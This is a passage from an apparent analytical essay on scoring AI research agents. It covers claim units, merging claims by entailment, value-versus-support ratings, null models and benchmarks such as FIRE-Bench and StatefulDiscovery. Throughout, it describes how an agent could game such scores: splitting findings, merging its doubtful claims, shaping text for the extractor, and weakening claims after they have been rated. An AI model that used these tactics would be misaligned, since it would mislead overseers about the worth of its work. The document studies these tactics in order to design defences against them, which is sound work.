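The researchers in Australia and Norway still had to do a study and write it up. Papers based on the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) give a better idea of what happens when both steps become easy. This large public health survey holds data on Americans' health and diet in a form that software can analyse immediately. For *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single factor to a single health condition.

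They found 341 such papers from about a decade. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in 2024 by 9 October, about 60 times the earlier annual rate. That leaves roughly 120 papers for 2022 and 2023, so the surge began before 2024.

These papers resemble the output that the model predicts for an agent with a fixed dataset. Many conditions have several interacting causes, which one study could examine together. Publishing a separate paper on each factor adds publications but explains the disease less well. Suchak and colleagues also found papers that used only certain years or groups of people without a clear reason, which suggests that some researchers tried several versions of an analysis and reported the one that worked.

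When factors are tested one at a time, there is also a risk of false positives, because about five of every 100 factors with no real link to a disease will appear to have one by the usual standard of significance. A correction for multiple testing raises that standard as the number of tests grows. Of 28 associations with depression, 13 remained significant after such a correction. The evidence for the other 15 is weaker than it appears when each paper is read alone, though those associations aren't necessarily false.

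That is the study's most useful result for anyone designing a score. A verifier who re-ran the code for each of the 28 papers separately could confirm every reported number, so a plain count of separately checked claims would give 28 points. The weakness appears only when someone considers all the tests together, including the unpublished ones.

The search showed that papers built to one pattern had multiplied, but it is less clear how much of this work AI did. Suchak and colleagues connect the surge with AI-assisted writing and analysis, and they suspect that paper mills, businesses that produce manuscripts for sale, are involved. AI use is plausible because the timing fits the spread of language models, and Fa and Culjak's vitamin D experiment showed that AI agents can do such analyses. But a person with a template can also write a formulaic paper, so we can't tell from the count alone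 how many of these 341 papers involved AI.

### From human careers to agents

Agents will probably respond to small rewards as researchers did to small payments. Australian universities published more for a few hundred dollars a paper, and Norwegian output grew while the value of a point fell. Giving a plain count only a small weight in an agent's reward offers little protection under the training formula described earlier, because the formula divides by the spread of rewards. If several reports score equally on everything else, training favours those with the higher count, however small the count's weight.

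AI research agents are also likely to shift towards whatever is easiest to get accepted. Australian researchers had a reason to prefer indexed journals, which auditors approved without question. An agent has the same reason to prefer claims about numbers its verifier can reproduce, and it can change its output far faster than a university can.

The University of Central Queensland told the Australian government that collecting, submitting and verifying its publications cost more than the publications earned. An AI research agent's operator would have many more claims to check and could start losing money sooner.

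Norway's reassuring results are harder to apply to research agents. Much of the growth there came from researchers who had been publishing little, and some of them presumably had worthwhile results to report. Research agents include no such group, so if a new scoring rule makes an agent report twice as many claims on the same budget, it must have found easier claims, divided its findings or become more efficient. Norway's weights also depended on specialists' existing rankings of journals, and the claims in an agent's report have no comparable ranking.

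Shared authorship matters only when an operator scores several agents separately. If each agent gets full credit for a joint claim, their totals will rise just as researchers' publication counts did. Dividing the credit, as Norway does, removes that gain but doesn't stop an agent from splitting its own findings.

Human researchers also have reasons for restraint that a plain count of claims does not give an agent. The astronomers wanted to advance knowledge, and they had to live with their colleagues' opinion of them. A researcher who publishes many slight papers may lose the respect of people who later decide on jobs and grants. A language model may have learned in earlier training to prefer substantial findings, but rewarding it for the number of claims works against that preference.

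The lack of evidence for widespread slicing among scientists is therefore only weak evidence that agents won't split their findings. No journal editor rejects an agent's claims for being too slight, so the designer has to decide how much a claim must contain to count.

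## Deciding what counts as one claim

An agent gains from splitting a finding whenever stating another claim takes less work than obtaining the finding did. A designer can do little about how much work a finding takes, but the choice of unit determines what an agent must do to add another claim. If each sentence counts as a claim, the agent can write another sentence, but if each experiment counts as one, it has to run another experiment.

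### One trial, many counts

Suppose an agent analyses a trial of a treatment for sleep apnoea in people who take long naps. The trial covers four age groups and three outcomes: evening blood pressure, morning blood pressure and daytime sleepiness. The treatment improves all three outcomes in every age group. The agent can report this result in several ways.

| What the agent reports | Calculation | Claims |
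|---|---|---|
| The treatment works | 1 | 1 |
| It works on each outcome | 3 | 3 |
| It works in each group on each outcome | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| How the effects in each pair of groups compare, on each outcome | 6 × 3 | 18 |
| It works in every possible set of groups, on every possible set of outcomes | 15 × 7 | 105 |

All of these claims rest on 12 numbers, the estimated effect in each group on each outcome. Subtracting these numbers from one another gives the 18 comparisons. Half of the comparisons follow from the other half, because the gaps between one age group and the other three determine the remaining gaps. A verifier who re-ran the code would still confirm all 18.

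The comparisons still have value, because a doctor deciding whom to treat may care more about them than about the overall effect. What should count as one claim depends on the question, so nobody can determine it from the data alone.

Breaking findings into the smallest possible claims doesn't tell us how many to count either. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) notes that people have long disagreed about what makes a claim atomic, and defines one as an indivisible fact about an individual or a relationship between individuals. This definition works for "Paris is the capital of France" but not for the trial, because an agent can divide any age group into narrower ones until each contains a single patient.

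Programs that extract claims divide ordinary prose differently too. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) compares four methods on the same material. After filtering for one of its tests, the number of claims ranged from 7,158 to 16,263. Changing the extraction program could therefore double a plain count. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the method also changed the share of claims in the same biographies that passed a factual check. Even one method can divide a text differently on a second run.

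### Units that existing systems use

On DeepResearch Bench, the agent mostly controls how many claims are counted. Du and colleagues use a language model to extract each statement in a report and the web page it cites. If several statements cite the same page for exactly the same fact, the model keeps one. It then checks whether each page supports its statement, and the score is the average number of supported statement-page pairs per task. In tests from April and May 2025, Google's Gemini agent averaged 111 pairs and OpenAI's averaged 41.

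The merging rule leaves two easy ways to add pairs. An agent can cite a second page for a fact it has already stated, or give each age group its own sentence, because those sentences don't state exactly the same fact. We can't tell from the published counts whether either agent did this, but an agent's count can be a poor guide to its quality. On a quality scale where 50 means equal to a reference report, Gemini scored 48.9 and OpenAI 47.0, despite the large gap in their counts. Two other systems had nearly equal counts, 32.9 and 32.5, but quality scores of 35.1 and 40.7.

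The count carries some information, since Gemini's reports also scored highest for comprehensiveness. Du and colleagues compared the judging model with people on 100 pairs, and it agreed with 96% of their "support" verdicts and 92% of their "not support" verdicts. They didn't test how well it merged claims in that comparison.

A list of reference claims takes some of this control away from the agent. *FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research questions from 30 published machine-learning papers and withheld the findings. One question was how a language model's accuracy depends on where the relevant document sits in a long input. The published answer is that accuracy is highest when the document is at the start or end and lowest when it is in the middle. A language model divides both the agent's conclusion and the published finding into claims. Precision is the share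 of the agent's claims that follow from a published claim, recall is the share of published claims that the agent recovered, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The best agent, tested in 2025, averaged an F1 of 46.7 out of 100.

Splitting can still raise precision. Suppose the published finding contains six claims and the agent also reports six, of which three match different published claims and three are wrong. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50. The agent then splits each matching claim in two. Six of its nine claims now match, so precision rises to 0.67. Recall stays at 0.50 because the agent has recovered nothing new, but F1 rises to 0.57. If the agent divides each matching claim into k parts,

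precision = 3k / (3k + 3) = k / (k + 1),

which approaches 1 as k grows, while F1 approaches 0.67. Recall limits the gain, whereas a plain count has no limit.

The agent could score higher by also merging the claims it is least sure of. If the three wrong claims became one, six of seven claims would match and precision would be 0.86. The extraction model might undo some of this merging by dividing the text differently, and Wang and colleagues did not train agents on the score. But they suggest using tasks of this kind for reinforcement learning, where an agent could learn to write so that the extraction model divides its text in the way that scores highest.

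Findings can be divided into claims unevenly even when nobody is trying to exploit the scoring. One agent concluded that a model's predictions of hospital costs and stays did not depend on a patient's race. Both a human annotator and the extraction program split this null result into four claims: no group received disproportionate predictions, the differences were small, they were not statistically significant, and the outputs were often identical. The published study reported differences between groups, so one wrong conclusion could count as four errors.

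Wang and colleagues found close agreement between human and automated extraction, with an F1 of 0.89, but some of their matches were generous. For example, they matched "accuracy recovers slightly when the document comes last" with a recommendation to put key content first. Those are different claims, and the recovery at the end is an essential part of the published finding.

An agent also loses precision for a sound finding that the original researchers didn't report. Depending on the agent, 4.5% to 10.9% of the unmatched claims were plausible alternatives to the published conclusion. This share is small, but these agents mostly failed at the original task, and a stronger agent might produce more such findings.

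Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, used a stricter kind of list. Before running any agents, they divided the main findings of three papers into checklists of 11, 12 and 10 "sub-discoveries". A language model then gave each item a 1 if the agent's report stated the finding with evidence and a 0 if it didn't. Nothing else in the report affected the score, so splitting findings or adding trivial ones didn't raise it. Station, their system of several cooperating agents, recovered 62.7% of the items on average. An author of one of the three papers marked six reports without seeing the model's marks and gave the same mark on 64 of 66 items.

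With a checklist, the designer decides how to split findings into items. One of the papers shows that a game-playing agent forms internal plans, and three of the 11 items on its checklist concern a single kind of experiment. A report earns one point for changing the plan, another for using a particular method to change it, and a third for testing the change on levels with both a short and a long solution. The checklist about language-model outputs has two items for fitting a relation to one set of data and testing it unchanged on another. One item is stricter, and a report that meets it will also meet the other, so the same work earns two points.

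A checklist also works only if someone already knows the answer. For two questions with no known answer, Du and Chung had to screen the findings themselves. They found a result they believe is new, about how to restore the transfer of a trait from one language model to another.

*FARS* uses a larger unit, a short paper on a single hypothesis. The system chooses its own hypotheses, and an automated reviewer decides which ones go ahead. Its 166 papers cost about $1,120 each, so an extra unit is far more expensive than an extra sentence. Volunteers wrote 282 reviews covering 140 of the papers. The mean rating was 3.17 on a 0–10 scale, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance, and no rating was above 6. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only two averaged a 6.

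The reviewers' main complaint, made in 46.8% of reviews, was that experiments used too few datasets or covered too few domains. The instructions had told them not to penalise papers for being short, so length alone doesn't explain the complaint. *FARS* attributes it partly to the short format and partly to papers that lacked the few experiments needed to support even a narrow claim. The reviewers saw only short papers from this system, so it is unclear how much a larger unit would have helped. Using the paper as the unit makes splitting findings harder, but it doesn't ensure that each paper contains enough evidence.

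### Fixing the unit before the work starts

A designer can combine parts of these approaches when nobody knows the answer in advance. The designer first writes down what counts as one unit, before the agent sees the data. For the apnoea trial, a unit could be a combination of one treatment, one outcome and one population, with the four age groups treated as a single population. The trial then contains three units, however many sentences the agent uses to describe them. If the agent expects the treatment to work better in older people, it can propose that comparison as a fourth unit, and give its reason, before the analysis begins.

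A standard form for claims makes such a rule easier to apply. *TriQua* (2026) breaks text into facts that each have a subject, a relation and an object, with other details as qualifiers. A designer could use this form and decide that changing a qualifier, such as the age group, does not create a new unit unless otherwise specified in the plan.

Fixing the units also fixes the number of statistical tests, so a verifier can correct for all of them, not just the ones the agent chose to report.

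The main drawback is that choosing sensible units takes time from an expert who understands the question well. The agent may also find something nobody anticipated. The designer can send such findings to a person, but most of them may be minor. In the paper on internal plans, one author rated 24 of Station's research proposals that fell outside the checklist and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5. The remaining quarter scored higher, which is a reason to still allow for unplanned work.

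### Merging claims that follow from one another

The next step is to remove claims that add nothing to the others. Claim A entails claim B if B must be true whenever A is true. "The treatment lowers evening blood pressure by six points in people over 60" entails "the treatment lowers evening blood pressure in people over 60", so a report that contains both should get credit once.

*Core* (2024) describes an entailment-based filter that runs after claims are extracted and before they are verified. It selects a set of claims that don't repeat one another. Users can give informative claims a higher weight to make the filter more likely to keep them. With equal weights, it may keep any claim from a chain like the one about blood pressure, including the vaguest.

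Merging can also go too far. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) gives the example of a list claiming that Microsoft released an AI chatbot, that Google released one, and that both companies did. The three claims contain only two facts. A filter that keeps only the strongest claim would keep the joint one and reduce the count to one. If the agent was wrong about Google, it would also lose credit for being right about Microsoft.

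To keep an agent from raising its score by splitting claims, the designer can divide every claim into the fixed units it covers and count each distinct unit once. For example, "The treatment works on all three outcomes" covers three units, one for each outcome. Three separate sentences about the outcomes cover the same units, so the agent gets the same score whether it writes the combined sentence, the three separate ones, or all four.

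Merging claims adds work to verification. Comparing every pair in a report with n claims takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or 4,950 for 100 claims. That number doubles if a model has to check entailment in both directions. Pairwise checks can still miss claims that follow only from several others together. For example, each of the trial's 18 comparisons between age groups follows from two effect estimates, but not from either one alone.

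Models also make mistakes when they merge claims. *DnDScore* (2024) applied the filter from *Core* to claims about people, after a program had added context to make each claim understandable on its own. Several claims about the musician Dr. Dre with the same meaning survived because the wording of the added context differed slightly. An agent could unintentionally get past such a filter by including different background details each time it restates a finding.

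Simpler methods can remove claims that are distinct. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) merges claims by comparing their words, with a similarity threshold of 0.8, where 1 means the same wording. "Treatment lowers evening blood pressure in women" and "treatment lowers evening blood pressure in men" share six of their seven words, which gives a similarity of 0.86 if all words count equally. The paper's method gives more weight to rarer words, so whether the two claims merge depends on what else the report contains. The method would also fail to merge a claim with a paraphrase that shares few of its words.

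A language model can follow more detailed rules, but existing rules mostly target repetition. *DailyReport* (2026) instructs the model to delete a claim when another fully covers it, but to keep claims with different data or a different focus, and to keep a fact twice if it appears in both the text and a table. These rules make sense for checking the accuracy of everything in a report. If used to count findings, they would leave all 12 group-by-outcome results in place, because each contains different data. AutoDiscovery, a research agent that searches for surprising results, also removes duplicate hypotheses. The designer still needs to set the units first, because removing duplicates is not enough to stop claim-splitting.

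### Counting per experiment

Claims can depend on the same evidence even if none follows from another. Blood pressure and sleepiness are different outcomes, but every result in the apnoea trial depends on how the researchers assigned patients to treatment. If they accidentally put healthier people in the treated group, all the results could be wrong.

In such cases, the designer can give each experiment one point and divide it among the planned units. If experiment j has mⱼ planned units and the verifier confirms uⱼ of them, the score is

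S = u₁/m₁ + u₂/m₂ + …

Each part of the nap study's five-part conclusion is worth a fifth of a point. The designer set the number of parts, m, at five before the analysis began, so the agent gains nothing by splitting a part further or leaving out a doubtful one.

This rule gives the agent less reason to learn as much as possible from an expensive experiment. Once it has confirmed the planned units, it earns no points for noticing something else in the data. It may also split experiments instead of claims. If it divides one trial of 4,000 people into two trials of 2,000, it can earn two points, although the margin of error in each is about 41% wider.

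The designer therefore has to define an experiment as carefully as a claim. Counting every run of an analysis would give a point to each of the 28 published associations with depression from the American health survey, while counting each dataset once would give the survey a single point however many unrelated questions it helps to answer. A useful test is to count two results as one if a single mistake could plausibly overturn both. The two opposing analyses of vitamin D and depression would then share a point. A study of noise and hearing from the same survey would usually earn its own, although a serious flaw in the survey's sampling could affect all three.

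### The case for small units

Some reformers of scientific publishing want units much smaller than a paper. A nanopublication is a single machine-readable assertion with a record of where it came from and who published it. Octopus, a publishing platform launched in Britain in 2022, lets researchers publish each stage of their research separately. A publication can be a problem, a hypothesis, a method, results, an analysis, an interpretation or a practical application, and each is linked to earlier work. Peer reviews also count as publications.

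Small units let researchers share work early. On Octopus, someone can publish a hypothesis without the means to test it, and someone else can supply the data. Requarth (2026) points out in *The next unit of science* that the journal paper was itself smaller than the treatises before it. Short papers let physicists in four cities exchange ideas quickly enough to develop quantum mechanics between 1925 and 1927.

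Small units are also easier to check. Requarth reports that OpenEval, a system from Lior Pachter's group at the California Institute of Technology, extracted nearly two million claims from about 16,000 papers in the journal *eLife*, or roughly 125 per paper. The system assessed 93% of the claims in a manuscript, while human reviewers covered 68% on average, and the two agreed 81% of the time. It also linked two papers that studied the same process in different brain circuits but did not cite each other.

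A smaller unit also makes partial credit possible. A scientist who carefully repeats one experiment, or gets a clear negative result, may not have enough for a paper, but with a smaller unit that work could still count towards a career. Similarly, an agent could get credit for answering part of a difficult question.

Critics object that dividing research into small claims loses the reasoning that connects them. Darwin doubted that he could make his theory scientific in a journal article, without room for the facts. Requarth argues that writing a full paper is a way of thinking, because the writer discovers where one result doesn't follow from another. A score based only on small claims gives an agent no reason to do that work. Interpretation was also the least accurate part of Kosmos's reports, so it most needs checking.

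Octopus and nanopublications were not designed to score agents, and both could be exploited if someone paid per publication. Octopus divides a study by stage, which limits splitting somewhat because a study has only so many stages, but one study could still earn seven payments instead of one. Nanopublications set no limit on how many pieces a study can be split into.

Most of the benefits of small units come from publishing and checking them separately, which doesn't require scoring them separately. A verifier can check all 125 claims in a paper and show readers which ones failed, while the agent gets one point per experiment. The agent then has no reason to split those 125 claims into 250.

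## Scoring the value of a claim separately from its support

Fixing the units in advance limits how many claims an agent can make from one result, but it doesn't ensure that the result is valuable. "Blood pressure rises with age" is a single unit and would pass any check. To score it lower than a discovery, a designer has to rate support and value separately. Support is how well the evidence presented backs the claim, and value is how much the claim, if true, adds to what was known.

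### Forty datasets without questions

In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) rated both the value and the support of claims made by five research agents, including their own. They took 40 real datasets, mostly in biology and social science, from three existing benchmarks and removed the accompanying questions. Each agent received the files, a description of the variables and an instruction to produce claims supported by evidence. It could run code up to 40 times per dataset but could not search the web. All five agents used the same language model, Qwen3.5-plus, so the results mainly reflect how each agent organised its work.

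A different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then rated every claim from 1 to 5 for support and for value. It rated support by comparing the claim with the output of the agent's analysis. It rated value as if the claim were true, by comparing it with the results of a fixed first-pass analysis of the same data. A claim that restates the first pass gets a 1, and a further association or subgroup difference gets a 3. A claim that identifies a confounder (a hidden common cause) gets a 4, and one that changes how to understand the whole dataset gets a 5. In the nap study, the age claim would get a 1, and the claim that sleep apnoea explains the link between naps and blood pressure would get a 4.

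The table lists the agents by their number of final claims. The last column counts claims rated at least 4 on both scales.

| Agent | How it works | Claims | Mean support | Mean value | High on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDiscovery | Searches for surprising results | 387 | 3.70 | 2.59 | 36 (9.3%) |
| Raw agent | Follows a simple instruction to explore and report | 381 | 4.22 | 2.47 | 47 (12.3%) |
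| OpenEvolve | Keeps altering an analysis program and retains the versions that score well | 351 | 4.78 | 1.44 | 16 (4.6%) |
| StatefulDiscovery | Keeps a record of hypotheses, rival explanations and evidence | 261 | 3.76 | 3.09 | 64 (24.5%) |
| SAGA | Revises its own goals and scoring functions as it works | 250 | 3.80 | 2.66 | 52 (20.8%) |

The two agents with the fewest claims had the most claims that scored high on both scales. Ranking the agents by the last column gives the order StatefulDiscovery, SAGA, the raw agent, AutoDiscovery and OpenEvolve, so AutoDiscovery falls from first to fourth.

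A plain count of verified claims would be lower than the number of final claims, because some would fail verification, but the average ratings show roughly how such a count would rank the systems. OpenEvolve's mean support rating is 4.78, and any claim rated below 4 is at least two points short of the maximum, so at most about one in nine of its claims can be rated that low. If a verifier passed everything rated 4 or more, over 300 of OpenEvolve's claims would pass, more than StatefulDiscovery or SAGA produced in total. A plain count would then rank OpenEvolve above both, although it had only a quarter as many claims rated high on both scales as StatefulDiscovery.

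Chen and colleagues also looked at what OpenEvolve's 351 claims were about. Of these, 74 were only statements that data were available or in a certain format. Of the other 277, 189 (68%) were simple associations between two variables or statistical summaries. These two groups make up three quarters of the claims. Removing the 74 claims about data raised the mean value only from 1.44 to 1.61, so filtering them out would not solve the problem.

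StatefulDiscovery's lead over SAGA is much less certain. The difference between 24.5% and 20.8% is small enough to be due to chance, and on the 21 biology datasets SAGA had more claims high on both scales, 37 to 33. OpenEvolve was last overall, but it had the most such claims of any agent, 12, on the six datasets from one benchmark.

### How far to trust the two ratings

The experiment did not reward agents for each claim. It therefore shows that a plain count of claims can rank agents badly, but not that rewarding the count makes agents write trivial claims.

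The judge that decided which of OpenEvolve's programs to keep also scored non-triviality, with instructions to mark down descriptive statistics and simple correlations, but OpenEvolve still reported them. There was no version without this criterion, so we can't tell whether it had any effect. Easy claims may have scored well enough on the judge's other criteria to make up for being trivial. If a designer adds value and support together, a trivial claim with perfect support still earns six points out of ten. Requiring a minimum score on each scale prevents strong support from making up for low value.

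Chen et al. checked the model's ratings against those of two colleagues with PhD-level training who were not authors on the paper. These annotators rated 120 claims on each scale using the same criteria.

| Scale | Comparison | Within one point | Mean difference | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | One person with the other | 98.3% | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| Value | Average of both people with the model | 91.7% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
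| Support | One person with the other | 96.6% | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Support | Average of both people with the model | 86.4% | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The annotators agreed slightly more about value than about support, even though value sounds more subjective, probably because they only had to judge what a claim added to a specific first-pass analysis, not how important it was to science. The model's typical error of about 0.6 points is large enough to move many claims across the threshold of 4. Errors of that size are less likely to overturn the comparison between 64 and 16 than the one between 64 and 52. Agreement on ordinary claims also doesn't show how the judge would perform once an agent had trained against it.

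Rewarding value can encourage agents to overclaim, because the value judge assumes that each claim is true. Chen and colleagues built their agent in stages, and when they added sets of competing hypotheses, mean value rose from 2.63 to 3.23 while mean support fell from 3.52 to 3.18. More interpretive claims are worth more if true, but they are harder to support. Requiring a minimum support score limits how much support an agent can give up for value.

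Even if only claims that score high on both value and support count, an agent could still earn two points by splitting one valuable claim into two, so the designer also needs fixed units for counting claims.

### Comparing claims with a baseline

The value scale depends on the first-pass analysis, which a designer can do the same way for any dataset. Before the agent starts, the designer runs a standard set of summaries and correlations and saves the results. The judge sees each claim next to those results and rates only what the claim adds to them.

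If the first pass used as the baseline is too simple, ordinary correlations will look like discoveries. A first pass also contains only what is easy to see in one dataset, so a fact specialists have known for decades can look new if finding it takes a complicated analysis. Chen and colleagues did not compare claims with the published literature.

A null model instead tests whether a random alternative would have done just as well. Nusrat and Nusrat's audit of Kosmos did this by comparing the system's proposed genes with random ones. The table gives each result and how often random genes did at least as well.

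| Hypothesis | Data | Result | Random alternatives at least as strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA repair genes predict the response to radiation | 4 cell lines | Correlation of −0.40 | 75.6% |
| OGT predicts how strongly one group of genes responds | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.23 | 34.1% |
| CDO1 predicts how strongly another group responds | 16 cell lines | Correlation of 0.70 | 0.39% |
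| A 12-gene signature ranks prostate patients by risk | 248 patients | Concordance of 0.613, where 0.5 is guessing | 1.66% |
| The same signature has a large effect on risk | 248 patients | Log hazard ratio of 0.899 | 37.4% |

In the last row, a standard significance test gave the signature's effect on risk a p-value of 0.007, which most journals would accept, but more than a third of random 12-gene signatures had an effect at least as large. A verifier who only re-ran the code would get the same p-value and miss this. The claim is true, but it gives little information about those 12 genes in particular. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that many gene sets partly measure how fast the tumour's cells are dividing, which already predicts the outcome.

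Even the result for CDO1 is less secure than it looks. Of 10,000 random genes, 39 (0.39%) did as well or better. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for a strong correlation, several would be expected to do this well by luck. A stricter null model would repeat the whole search on scrambled data and record the best gene each time. Nusrat and Nusrat think Kosmos may also have chosen CDO1 based on the literature about metabolism and stress, which would make luck a less likely explanation. They tested the claim on the same data Kosmos used, so it still needs a test on new data.

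For the nap study, a null model could replace nap length with other entries in the sleep diaries. If bedtime and coffee drinking predict evening blood pressure just as well, the result isn't specific to naps. Age would predict blood pressure much better than randomly chosen diary entries, so this null model would not remove the trivial claim about age, but the first-pass baseline would.

### Selecting unique and informative claims

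*Core*, the filter that removes repeated claims before verification, can also remove trivial ones. It was designed for factual text, such as biographies, and works in five steps:

1. A language model extracts the claims from the text.
2. The designer, or another model, lists statements that are true of almost anything in the subject area. For biographies, these include "this person exists" and "this person breathes".
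3. A model estimates how probable each extracted claim is, given each of those statements. The claim's weight is the smallest resulting value of −log P, where P is the probability. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 0.98 has a weight of 0.02, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3.
4. An optimisation program selects the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim entails another.
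5. The verifier checks only the selected claims.

Equal weights don't determine whether the program keeps "the treatment lowers blood pressure" or "the treatment lowers blood pressure by six points in people over 60". With these weights, it keeps the more specific claim, which is less probable and so has a higher weight. The weights also remove the benefit of splitting a claim into independent parts. The probability of the whole claim is the product of the probabilities of its parts, and logarithms turn products into sums, so the parts together weigh the same as the whole.

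To test the filter, the researchers trained a small language model, Mistral 7B, to write trivial or repetitive biographies. They scored the biographies with FactScore, which measures the percentage of claims in a text that Wikipedia supports.

| Score | Ordinary biographies | Trivial biographies | Repetitive biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactScore alone | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| FactScore with Core | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |

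Without the filter, the worst writing got the highest scores. Even GPT-2, a 2019 model with very little factual knowledge, scored 82.2% after the researchers trained it to write trivial biographies. With the filter, it scored 0.7%. On medical questions, the filter also lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, either because those answers contained many easy claims or because the filter removed some good ones.

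The models in this test learned to write trivial text from examples. They could not search for ways around the filter, as an agent in reinforcement learning would. FactScore is also a percentage, so the test doesn't show what would happen to a count. Counting the selected claims equally would still give a full point to any claim just informative enough to pass the filter, so it would be better to include the weights in the score.

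The second step would be the hardest to adapt to research. "This person breathes" is an easy statement to think of, but a list for the nap study would have to cover whatever doctors already know about sleep and blood pressure, because any known fact missing from it could look informative.

### Points for controls and robustness

A designer can also reward the tests that make a claim worth believing. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthInsightBench*, built a benchmark this way from 40 published studies in ten fields. The agent gets a study's data and a neutral goal but not its conclusions. A model then judges each of the agent's claims on 29 items, which add up to 100 points:

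| What the items cover | Points available | Share earned by the agents tested |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable evidence that matches the claim | 45 | 78–81% |
| Robustness to changes in the sample or method | 15 | 9–14% |
| Controls, including tests of rival explanations | 15 | 11–16% |
| Confirmation on separate data | 10 | Under 1% |
| Novelty | 10 | 83–87% |
| A clear statement of what would refute the claim | 5 | 29–33% |

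The agent gets no credit for proposing a test unless it also runs it. In the nap study, it could earn control points by shuffling the nap lengths among participants to see whether its method still finds a link, and by testing whether sleep apnoea explains the result.

The score for a task depends mainly on the agent's two best distinct claims:

score = 0.6 × best claim + 0.2 × second-best claim + bonuses − penalty.

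One bonus, worth up to 10 points, rewards up to four distinct claims that each score at least 40. A second bonus, also worth up to 10 points, rewards agreement with the original study. The agent loses 5 points for each claim that its own results clearly contradict, up to 10 points in total.

Under this rule, a fifth good claim adds nothing to the first bonus, while raising the best claim from no marks to full marks for controls and robustness adds 18 points to the score. The agent therefore gains more by testing its best claim thoroughly than by looking for many others.

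Yang and colleagues tested four coding agents running on the same model. The agents scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100, a range too narrow to separate them. All four documented their analyses well but rarely tested whether their conclusions would hold up, a weakness that a plain count of claims would not penalize.

The benchmark is less effective against trivial claims. By its published weights, a perfectly documented claim that blood pressure rises with age could earn all 45 points for evidence, plus 4 of the 10 novelty points because the agent formed the claim from the data. Four distinct claims like this would give a task score of 0.6 × 49 + 0.2 × 49 + 10 = 49.2, about ten points below the real agents' scores. Adding to existing knowledge is worth only 6 points per claim. A designer who wants to discourage trivial claims should make value a requirement, as Chen and colleagues do,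 rather than a small part of the score.

The scores also come from a single run per task and one judging model that nobody has yet calibrated against experts. The narrow range may partly reflect the agents' shared base model, so it is weak evidence of how agents built on stronger models would perform.

### Rewording a claim until it passes

Weakening a claim means rewording it to say less until it passes verification. Suppose the agent claims that long naps raise evening blood pressure, and the verifier rejects this because the data show only an association. The agent can change "raise" to "are associated with higher". If that fails, it can claim that the association exists in some age groups, or that sleep habits and blood pressure are related in some way. Each version follows from the one before, so it is at least as likely to be true.

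Some weakening of claims is good practice. Google's research agent Science One does it by design. Meng and Pfister (2026) write in *Science One Framework* that claims which go beyond their evidence are "restated conservatively rather than removed". Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) explain in *ScientistOne* that the agent links each factual claim to a source, such as a line in an experiment log, as it drafts a paper. A verifier compares the two, and a language model rewrites any sentence that doesn't match. The agent still deletes claims that it cannot support at all.

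The resulting papers are easier to trust. In 15 papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims matched the log to within 5%, and most of the 12 failures were errors in extracting the numbers. An automated reviewer accepted six of the 15 papers, but no more than two of 15 from any of the four other systems tested. The rejected papers tended to contain exaggerations that the verifier missed, such as "near-optimal", while the conclusions in the accepted papers were more careful, though based on the same data. But Meng and colleagues note that their checks do not cover novelty or significance, so a paper could pass all of them without containing anything new.

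Weakening a doubtful claim can also preserve information that deleting it would lose. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) tested five language models on two sets of factual questions. They found that replacing doubtful claims with vaguer ones produced fewer errors than deleting them, for the same amount of retained information.

A plain count of supported claims rewards making claims vaguer, even when the lost detail was worth keeping. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of editing 11,705 claims written by GPT-5.4 in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified*. Their measure of detail gives a supported claim 1 if it keeps its original wording and 0.6 if it has been made vaguer. The plain counts below are calculated from their figures.

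| Editing rule | Claims kept | Share supported | Plain count | Supported detail, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 11,705 | 92.3% | 10,804 | 92.3% |
| Delete doubtful claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 10,690 | 91.3% |
| Weaken or delete, with tuned thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 10,935 | 92.6% |
| Weaken or delete, with stricter fixed thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 10,876 | 85.8% |

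With tuned thresholds, the system weakened only about 260 claims, and both the count and the supported detail rose slightly. With the stricter thresholds, it weakened about 2,100, and the count was still higher than with no editing, even though the text had lost a noticeable amount of supported detail. The count rose only slightly because most of the original claims were already correct. An agent can gain more by weakening claims that often fail, such as Kosmos's interpretations.

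Giving more credit for detailed claims reduces this incentive. Goren and colleagues measure how much a claim narrows down the possibilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. Saying that someone was born in London scores 0.39, because few people in the database they used were born there. "Born in England" scores 0.28, and "is a person" scores 0. If supported claims earned these scores, an agent that was 95% sure of England would have a higher expected score by saying London whenever it was more than about 67% sure of London. If every supported claim counted equally, it would always do at least as well by saying England. It is much harder to count the possibilities that a claim about naps and blood pressure rules out.

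A simpler safeguard is to compare the new wording with the old. *Features as Rewards* (2026) instructs its grader to fail a correction that replaces a specific year with a whole century, but to allow cautious wording if the specific details remain. A research agent needs more freedom, because sometimes the evidence supports only the vaguer claim. The designer can accept that claim and rate its value again.

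The judge has to rate a claim's value on the same final wording that the verifier checks for support. If the judge rates the first draft instead, an agent can write a bold claim to get a high value rating, then weaken it so that it passes the support check.

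## Replacing the plain count with ratios, caps and penalties

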